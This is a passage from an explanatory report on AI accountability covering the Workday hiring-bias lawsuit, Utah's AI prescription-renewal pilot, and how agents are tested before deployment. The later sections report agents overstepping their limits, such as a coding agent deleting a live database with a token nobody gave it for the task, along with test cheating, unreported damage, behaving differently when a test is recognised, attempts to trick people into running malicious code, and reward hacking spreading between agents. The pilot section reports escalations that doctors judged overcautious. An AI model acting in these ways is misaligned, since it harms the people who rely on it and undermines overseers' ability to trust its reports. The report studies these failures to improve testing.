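### Two meanings of "agent"

Lin's ruling uses "agent" in the legal sense of a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The agent in the ruling is Workday itself. An AI agent, by contrast, is software, which cannot own money or pay damages.

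A company can be an employer's legal agent even if the software it supplies isn't an AI agent. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting and grades the match as strong, good, fair or low. It doesn't pursue a goal over several steps, but Workday could still be the employer's legal agent if the employer relies on those grades to screen people out. Conversely, if the hotel chain built its own AI agent and let it reject applicants, the chain alone would be liable, because it wouldn't have delegated the decision to another company.

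Agency law usually serves to make a principal vicariously liable for its agent's acts. Workday argued that the word "agent" had only this effect in discrimination law. Lin read the statutes as making the agent liable too, and cited federal appeals court rulings that had done the same. Employers remain responsible when they delegate, so an applicant can sue both the employer and its agent.

Lin reached a similar result under California law in June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday's liability under state law depends on its own conduct, so applicants don't first have to prove that an employer broke the law.

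### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley's age claim to go ahead provisionally as a collective action, in which other people can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Three conditions define that phrase:

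- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Workday said nobody could meet this definition because its software does not recommend people. Lin replied that a "low" grade from Candidate Skills Match could count as a refusal to recommend. She left the parties to work out whether "fair" or "good" would count too.

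Lin also held that members need not show they would have got the job. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which is enough to seek an order stopping the practice. Members seeking money may have to prove more about their own qualifications. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. She answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

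Far fewer people joined. The deadline to opt in was 7 March 2026, according to Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), and just over 15,000 people had done so. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions as well, which would automatically include affected applicants unless they opted out.

Courts disagree about whether rejected applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. Lin ruled again in March 2026 that they can, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only existing employees can. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to the case summary in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could still overturn her ruling after years of litigation.

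### Workday's defence

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class actions and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Its arguments are mostly about who made the decisions and whether its AI was involved (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

Workday says that, as a vendor, it "made none of the decisions" being challenged. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each one chooses which features to turn on and whom to reject. This defence is good where employers set their own criteria, and Strydom (2026) warns in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that employers will have to explain those settings themselves. The defence is weaker where a recruiter sees a grade and follows it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between candidates, with or without help from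 a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

Workday also says, in what may be its best argument, that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, so roughly four in five of the employers could not have used them. The three features, Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, also came from two separate companies that trained them on different data, so a disparity in one would not prove a disparity in the others.

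Workday also takes the same declarations as a sign that its features made no difference, because applicants reported rejection or silence from both sets of employers. That doesn't follow. Suppose a feature cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 10 to 8 per cent while younger applicants' chance stayed at 10, an impact ratio of 0.80. An older applicant who applied for 50 jobs would expect four interviews instead of five. Nobody could detect that difference from personal experience, and both sets of employers would look equally discouraging. Detecting it would take data on a great many applicants.

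### Who can measure the disparity

Those data have proved hard to obtain. Workday tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data, code and results. Workday's lawyers had chosen the test data and used the results to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no right to obtain them from its customers on demand. But she ordered Workday to produce government filings about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire. Judge Lin upheld the privilege ruling in June.

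The records that the plaintiffs have obtained do not include age. According to Workday's filing, their expert therefore did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. More than three years into the lawsuit, the plaintiffs have no impact ratio for the age claim, which 15,000 people joined.

*The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, treats the privilege ruling as a model to copy. It advises clients to keep confidential testing done for legal advice separate from testing done for regulators. It also notes that a company that cites favourable test results in its defence risks having to disclose the data behind them.

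A reasonable argument for this secrecy is that companies would run fewer tests and fix fewer problems if every unfavourable result became evidence against them. But a confidential test helps applicants only if the company acts on it, and a company could keep its most thorough test private while publishing a less demanding one. Compulsory audits with a fixed method, like New York's, address that problem because the employer cannot choose whether to publish. Lawyers could still keep exploratory work on fixing a bad result confidential.

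The strongest practical argument for holding vendors responsible is that they could test for bias with more data than a single employer has. An employer that receives 40 applications from each group cannot reliably tell a fair tool from a biased one, while a vendor with thousands of customers could detect even a small gap by combining their records. Workday's contracts currently bar it, in general, from looking at applicants' confidential data, but a contract could let the vendor calculate selection rates by group without seeing names. If vendors are liable for biased tools, they have a reason to ask for that clause.

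Private lawsuits also matter more because the federal government has cut back its own enforcement. The EEOC supported Mobley's argument in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the government went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that such enforcement contradicts the main federal law against employment discrimination. Neither the order nor the memo repeals the law Mobley is suing under. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

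## Utah's AI prescription renewals: authority granted in stages

Anyone can read the contract under which Utah lets an AI agent renew prescriptions, whereas rejected job applicants have spent years trying to find out how Workday tested its software. The contract sets how many of the agent's decisions doctors must check before they start checking fewer. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The system is more clearly an AI agent than MiDAS or nH Predict, because it questions patients, looks up their prescriptions and can send a renewal to a pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), released on 6 January, describes the programme as the first in the country to let an AI system take part legally in renewal decisions.

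### What the agent may do

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to relax state rules for companies that want to test AI under supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets Doctronic's terms. For twelve months, the state division that licenses doctors would take no action against Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals. Federal law technically doesn't allow this either, and Utah cannot waive it, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

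The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers.

Suppose a patient is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. An outside service first confirms the patient's identity. The patient then photographs the pill bottle, and the agent reads the name, drug and dose from the label. It checks these against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the agent passes the request to a doctor.

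If the records match, the agent asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor, which takes the teacher some extra time but isn't a refusal. The teacher can also ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

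### What 250 patients can prove

In phase one, a doctor reviews the agent's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription reaches a pharmacy. In phase two, the agent sends renewals directly to pharmacies, and doctors afterwards review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. In phase three, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Press reports have also given the first threshold as 250 prescriptions for each class of drug. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total, but the state later changed it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval.

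If doctors find no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, because *n* cases without an error rule out only rates above about 3/*n*. If they find none in all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the rate could still be as high as 0.24 per cent. At that rate, an agent that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make about 240 serious errors.

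Even these limits apply only to the average over the drugs patients happen to take. Spread evenly over 192 drugs, 250 patients would be 1.3 per drug and 1,250 would be 6.5. In practice, a few common drugs would account for most requests. Far more people take atorvastatin for cholesterol than flecainide for an irregular heartbeat, so under the original rule the agent could have finished phase one without receiving any requests for many of the drugs on the list.

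The new rule is better. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, and if the Office's groups match them, phase one now covers at least 250 prescriptions in each class, or 2,250 in total. That minimum would average about 50 prescriptions for each of the five drugs that prevent blood clots, but only about six for each of the roughly forty cardiovascular drugs.

However, the new rule counts prescriptions, while the old one counted patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the average patient renews two drugs from the same group, 250 prescriptions represent only 125 people. A patient's two renewals aren't independent trials, because an agent that overlooks the patient's kidney disease may get both wrong.

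The monthly sample in phase three would reveal a common fault quickly but could miss a rare one for some time. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000. A 5 per cent sample has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one of that month's errors. After three months the chance rises to 78 per cent, but by then about 30 patients will have received a renewal they should not have had. The sample is still far better evidence than the appeals Michigan's managers mostly had to rely on.

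The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the agent and how often patients ask for a human. It sets no threshold for any of these measures, although the Office says a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it advances. Nor does it set a limit on how much harm is acceptable. One possible limit would return all the anti-clotting drugs to phase one after a single serious bleed that a proper check would have prevented.

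### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the rest, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as a lab result.

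A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals. In 97 per cent of all recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate, Fierce Healthcare reported. Doctors endorsed 69 per cent of the escalations and considered the other 31 per cent overcautious.

At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests and escalate the other 280. The first doctor would accept about 655 of the recommended renewals, and the second would accept about 43 more. Both would want more information on the remaining 22. About 87 of the escalations would be unnecessary.

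Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 200 cases, the agent recommended 144 renewals, and the true rate of agreement is probably between 85 and 95 per cent. If there were 50, it recommended 36, and the range widens to roughly 78 to 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure deserves less weight than the 91 per cent figure because the second doctor saw only renewals that the first had questioned. The extra review could therefore only raise the agreement rate. If both doctors decided by coin toss, the same procedure would raise agreement from 50 to 75 per cent. A fair test would also give the second doctor some renewals that the first had accepted. If the second doctor questioned 9 per cent of those too, both doctors would have accepted only about 83 per cent of the agent's recommendations.

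The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between doctors is a more sensible standard than perfect agreement, because competent doctors differ. But measuring it requires two doctors to judge the same random cases independently. The published percentages imply that the second doctor sided with the first in about a third of the disputed cases. Those cases were the difficult ones, so that rate is a poor guide to how often doctors agree in general.

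### When the agent and the doctor are both wrong

Suppose the retired teacher forgets to mention last week's blood test, which showed failing kidneys. The agent recommends renewing the lisinopril. The reviewing doctor sees nothing wrong in the answers the agent collected and agrees. This counts as a success in the results, because the doctors used the information the agent had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate.

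Agreement can also make the agent look worse than it is, because when the two disagree, the doctor may be wrong. It measures how closely the agent's decisions resemble a doctor's, but it doesn't measure whether patients stay well, which is what they care about.

Doctronic must report any harm it learns of from a renewal. But hospital staff who treat a patient for bleeding may not know that an AI agent renewed the prescription, so the harm may go unreported. About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's analyses rated the risk in disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. This is mildly reassuring, but a small pilot would probably have produced the same record even if the system seriously harmed 1 patient in 500.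 Doctronic could learn more by phoning a random sample of patients after 90 days to ask about side effects and hospital visits.

Routine requests also don't show how the agent handles people who try to deceive it. Outside testers who posed as hostile users found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the agent from authorising controlled substances.

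Doctronic's most impressive figure is even less direct evidence of patient outcomes. Its proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Pavelle and Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, helped write the study. Urgent-care patients need a diagnosis and treatment for a new problem, such as a sore throat, whereas an agent renewing a prescription has to find out whether anything has changed for a patient who already takes the drug. A study of urgent care also doesn't test whether the agent can read a pill bottle or notice that another doctor has changed the dose.

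The criterion seems loose even for urgent care. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 per cent of cases, so in at least 91 of the 500 visits the treatment plans aligned although the diagnoses differed. That can be harmless, since many minor illnesses are treated with the same rest and fluids, but it makes 99.2 per cent agreement on treatment plans easier to reach.

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations the doctors found overcautious. That would turn some of the 87 unnecessary escalations per 1,000 requests into quick approvals, but it might do the same to some of the 193 justified ones. The results so far would also describe an older version of the agent. State officials, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, TechTarget reported.

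### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, sent a letter calling for the programme's immediate suspension. Eleven of its fourteen members signed it. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and new drug interactions and considers whether the dose is still right. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

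The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that other medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the state could cancel it at any time. They invited the board to examine the results and help assess future proposals. The two sides later set up a joint working group.

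The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, when suspending the pilot would have prevented little harm if the reviewing doctors were doing their job. It is a much weaker defence of phases two and three, when a doctor may review the decision only after the patient has taken the pills, or not at all.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians, related specialists and students, wrote to the board about those later phases in June. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the agent is safe to work independently, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe, effective and equitable. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much.

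Automation bias would weaken the evidence from phase one as well. In the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, participants largely adopted the preferences of a biased AI, and a doctor with a long queue of mostly correct renewals might also defer to the AI. Doctronic could test for this by planting requests with known errors in the queue. If doctors caught half of them, a clean record with 250 patients would rule out only error rates above 2.4 per cent, twice the earlier limit.

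The published results don't include the bias assessment needed to test whether the agent is equitable. The Office planned to collect data on effects across patient groups later in the pilot. It has heard anecdotally that patients benefit because the agent works in several languages, but the agent might take a poorer medical history in some languages than in others. A few hundred cases would be too few to detect a difference unless it were very large.

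### The harm of missed medication

Refusing or delaying renewals also harms people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) cites an estimate linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking medication as prescribed. About 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. If the teacher runs out of pills during that wait, their blood pressure may rise even though no doctor decided to stop the treatment.

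This is the best argument for the pilot, but the number of deaths overstates what faster renewals could achieve. Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, which would be 37,500 deaths if the same share applied to deaths. That share includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and faster renewals do not lower the price, so they could prevent fewer deaths than that, perhaps far fewer. Three months after launch, the Office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

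The Office also compares the agent with ordinary care. Covering doctors approve many renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on the pharmacy's own records. But the Office concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and that past test results matter most in chronic illness.

The agent normally sees which prescriptions a patient has filled, but not the patient's full medical record. The Office considered requiring patients to share that record or have a video visit before renewal. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend sharing the record or booking a free video visit, and note the reason if a patient declined. The Office argued that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot could help most, and that the drug list already left out those that need routine laboratory monitoring.

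The memorandum's own safeguards undermine the second reason. The Office proposed that Doctronic have current lab results on file before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, and a recent blood test before renewing chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can upset the body's salt balance. All four drugs were on the list. A strict record requirement for a few drugs like these would protect the patients most at risk while leaving most renewals as easy as before.

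### A malpractice policy and a $200 cap

If the agent renews a patient's apixaban despite warning signs of internal bleeding and the patient suffers a serious haemorrhage, the agreement preserves every legal remedy the patient would otherwise have. The state gives up only its power to punish Doctronic for the renewal. However, the agreement doesn't stop Doctronic from using its contract with the patient to limit what the patient can claim.

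The Office found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages on each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The basic service is free and a video visit costs $39, so a patient who paid only for visits would need six of them in six months to raise the cap above $200.

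A court might refuse to enforce such terms against an injured patient, but some patients would read them and give up. A lawyer paid a share of the winnings might also decline a case that could be worth only $200.

The Office demanded that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals, and exempt those renewals from the cap. The State of Utah lists updates to the terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements, and the Office says its agreements now forbid companies to "broadly" disclaim liability for medical harm. Neither gives the new wording, so it is unclear whether the cap still applies to AI renewals. Flecainide is confirmed to be off the drug list, as the Office also demanded, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, has been removed too.

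Doctronic has what it calls a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The state requires companies in these pilots to carry insurance that covers AI-related errors or insure themselves. But liability insurance generally pays only what the company legally owes, so an enforceable $200 cap would also limit the insurer's payment.

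Even without the disclaimers, the patient would have to establish who was at fault. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, told Marketplace that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility. A licensed doctor's name appears on every AI renewal, and the Office describes that doctor as accountable. Yet under the signed agreement, the licensing division will not discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the agent decided. The patient could still sue the doctor, but in phase three might struggle to show that a doctor who never saw the request did anything wrong.

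Doctronic could defend against a negligence claim by pointing out that busy doctors also renew prescriptions without checking recent lab results, and could quote the state's memorandum in support. The patient would have one advantage over the people suing UnitedHealth and Workday, because Doctronic promised to log every decision the agent makes and keep the log available for review. The log could show whether the agent asked about bleeding and what the patient replied.

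### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic's initial twelve months ended in October 2026. The Office must decide on any extension, and by early December there was no public report of a decision. Without an extension, the agent has lost its authority to renew prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after the January announcement, and there has been no public sign since of a move to phase two. The state had started an independent review of the results, but the findings were not public by early December.

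Two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, have agreements for prescription refills. In October Utah announced further pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, along with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla Health's acne system may diagnose mild cases and treat them with topical medicines such as creams, which goes beyond renewing a doctor's existing prescription.

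TechTarget reported that Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an AI tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah's new pilots expand AI's role differently, because each needs its own agreement and the state now sends new proposals to outside evaluators. Even so, Utah authorised AI to start treatments before it had published an independent assessment of how well AI renews prescriptions.

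## General-purpose agents: what testing before deployment misses

Doctronic's agent does one job with a fixed list of drugs. A general-purpose agent, such as a coding agent that writes and runs software, can do anything its tools and passwords allow, including things nobody thought to test. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings.

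### The agent's mistake and the token's powers

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, the agent ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also delete live data, and Railway's programming interface carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

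On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the missing data by Sunday, both companies confirmed to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

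The agent used a credential that nobody had given it for this task, and it assumed without checking that the volume belonged only to the staging copy. Neither mistake would have mattered much if the credential had worked only for web addresses, because Railway would have refused the request. A delay would also have helped: Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface did not until Railway changed it that week.

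PocketOS and Railway disagree about who was to blame for the token's broad permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. On either account, PocketOS was storing a token that nobody there knew could delete its live data.

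When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. That list is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything in its conversation. It does suggest that the agent had instructions against destructive commands and that they failed to stop it. Crane concluded that written instructions are only advice to a model, and that limits have to be enforced through the access tokens and interfaces it uses.

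Nobody knows how common such incidents are. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports and classifies 622 as destructive actions. An AI classifier assigned the labels, and nobody verified the reports. The collection also doesn't count the tasks that went well, so it can't provide an error rate.

### Checking what the agent did along the way

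A tester can check a credit-scoring formula by comparing the number it gives for a set of inputs with the right answer. An agent instead produces a trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of its reasoning, its actions and their results. Many failures are visible only in the trajectory, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026).

Final scores can be badly misleading because models sometimes cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises that required finding a hidden string of text. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the exercises, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. When they cheated, they did things like look up a published solution or read the answer from the files that ran the test.

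Testers usually start with a suite of staged scenarios. Each one sets up a starting state, gives the agent a task, and specifies what must and must not have changed by the end. A PocketOS scenario would include a mismatched credential, a powerful token in an unrelated file, and an imitation of the hosting service. The agent would pass if it reported the mismatch and left the volume alone. The tester has to inspect the volume because the agent's closing message may omit the damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. A tester who checked only the free space would have recorded a success, even though the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

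Reading the full record of every test run by hand is slow, so the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses another AI model to look for cheating by agents in its tests. The monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats the monitor's counts as minimums.

Huo and colleagues report that there is no accepted standard for how many test scenarios are enough, and that developers rely on their own judgement. In open-source agent projects, only 7 to 8 per cent of tests cover qualities such as security, performance and resilience.

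### Ten steps and eight runs

Suppose the agent that handles the baker's loan application gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and that an error at one step is independent of errors at the others. The chance of getting ten steps right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

An agent that looks reliable at every step can still make at least one mistake in 40 per cent of applications. Huo and colleagues note that an agent working through a loan application with many documents might make hundreds of requests to other software. If an agent takes 200 steps and is 99 per cent reliable at each, it will complete only 13 per cent of applications without a mistake.

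The same agent can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. A single pass is therefore weak evidence. If an agent completes a task correctly on 90 per cent of attempts, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.90⁸ ≈ 0.43.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which is often not true. If all the step errors fall in the same 5 per cent of applications, perhaps those with unreadable scans, then 95 per cent of applications go through without an error instead of 60 per cent. If no application has more than one error, ten steps with a 5 per cent error rate produce errors in half of them. The true share of applications without errors can be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent, so the bank has to measure complete runs. An agent may also notice and correct an error, so a run with a mistake can still produce the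 right result.

Repeated runs show whether an agent's failures are scattered or always hit the same cases. Two agents may each get 90 per cent of a bank's loan applications right, but one fails at random while the other always gets the same ten in every 100 wrong. If the bank runs each of 100 applications eight times, the erratic agent will get about 43 of them right all eight times, and the consistent one will get 90. The bank can't tell the two apart from a single run of each application. The consistent agent is easier to fix, since the bank can send applications like those ten to a loan officer. Until it does, though, the same applicants will get the wrong decision every time, and applying again won't help them.

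Correlated errors are most dangerous when a bank uses one agent to check another. In an experiment in *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one agent worked in a sandbox (a sealed-off test computer), and a second copy continued from the files the first had left. Both broke the rules in four times as many runs as they would have if their errors had been independent. For example, if each agent broke the rules in 10 per cent of runs, a bank that assumed independence would expect both to do so in 1 per cent of runs but would see it in 4 per cent.

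### Breaking things on purpose

An agent that works well under normal conditions may behave very differently when something breaks, as happened at PocketOS with a mismatched credential. Testers can deliberately make a tool time out, return data in an unfamiliar format or become unreachable, then watch whether the agent retries, guesses or asks for help. They can also have a payment service accept an instruction without confirming it, to see whether the agent sends the instruction again and pays twice. Huo and colleagues say that current software for building agents rarely lets testers inject faults like these.

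Limits on tools are much easier to test. The tester takes the agent's own credentials and tries every forbidden action by hand on a copy of the system. At PocketOS, the tester would have used the web-address token to request the deletion of a volume on an imitation hosting service, and the deletion would have succeeded. If the token's permissions block an action, they should block it every time, whichever model makes the request, so one attempt per action is normally enough. Ruling out rare errors by watching the agent's behaviour takes many thousands of runs.

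A bank should therefore block the actions it can and use its test runs on the ones it has to allow. It will always have to allow some. For example, the agent needs permission to refuse loans, so no token can stop it from wrongly refusing the baker.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model may also behave differently when it is being tested, even if nobody programmed it to.

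Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They asked models how likely each one was to come from a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. People would do so 92 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Both models and people found tests of agents easier to spot than tests of chatbots. Much stronger models have come out since, and they would probably score higher.

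Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. Zhao and colleagues told an agent in its instructions that a checkpoint would screen its actions. It abandoned the task in 181 of 400 runs, more often than one would predict from the records of agents that had not been told. The warning made this agent more cautious. If a bank's agent is more careful when it recognises a test than when it handles real applicants, the test makes it look safer than it is.

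More realistic tests could catch some of what is missed, but they can also be dangerous. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions in tests AISI ran in July 2026, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. Some of these actions took place online, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker). An agent with live internet access can affect people who never agreed to take part in a test.

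A bank can test an agent more safely in what is often called shadow mode, where the agent processes real applications alongside the loan officers but none of its actions take effect. Because the applications are real, they contain few clues that a test is under way. Shadow mode works best for short tasks, because once the agent does something that would have changed what happens next, such as asking an applicant for another document, the testers have to invent the reply.

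### Agents that copy a cheat

Organisations increasingly run agents in teams that share files and see each other's work, but most tests examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether cheating spreads. Each agent had to write a program and check it with a set of tests, but one test was faulty and always failed correct code. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it rigged its program to pass the faulty test.

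When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, because the rejected program still gave them a working method. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. Without an accepted label, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning because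 the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

Something similar could happen at the baker's bank if the loan system rejects any file with a blank income field and one agent fills the blank with a guess. The system accepts the file, and other agents that consult past files find an example of how to get a file accepted. Each agent might have left the field blank and asked for help when the bank tested it alone.

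The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The cheating did not always persist. In networks of 256 agents, those with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time and the rest 2 per cent, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules when the same networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any condition, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

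A bank should include other agents' work in the test, with a few bad examples. It should also be slow to mark work as accepted, and Vaid suggests doing this only after checks that the agents cannot see. A later correction helps somewhat. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

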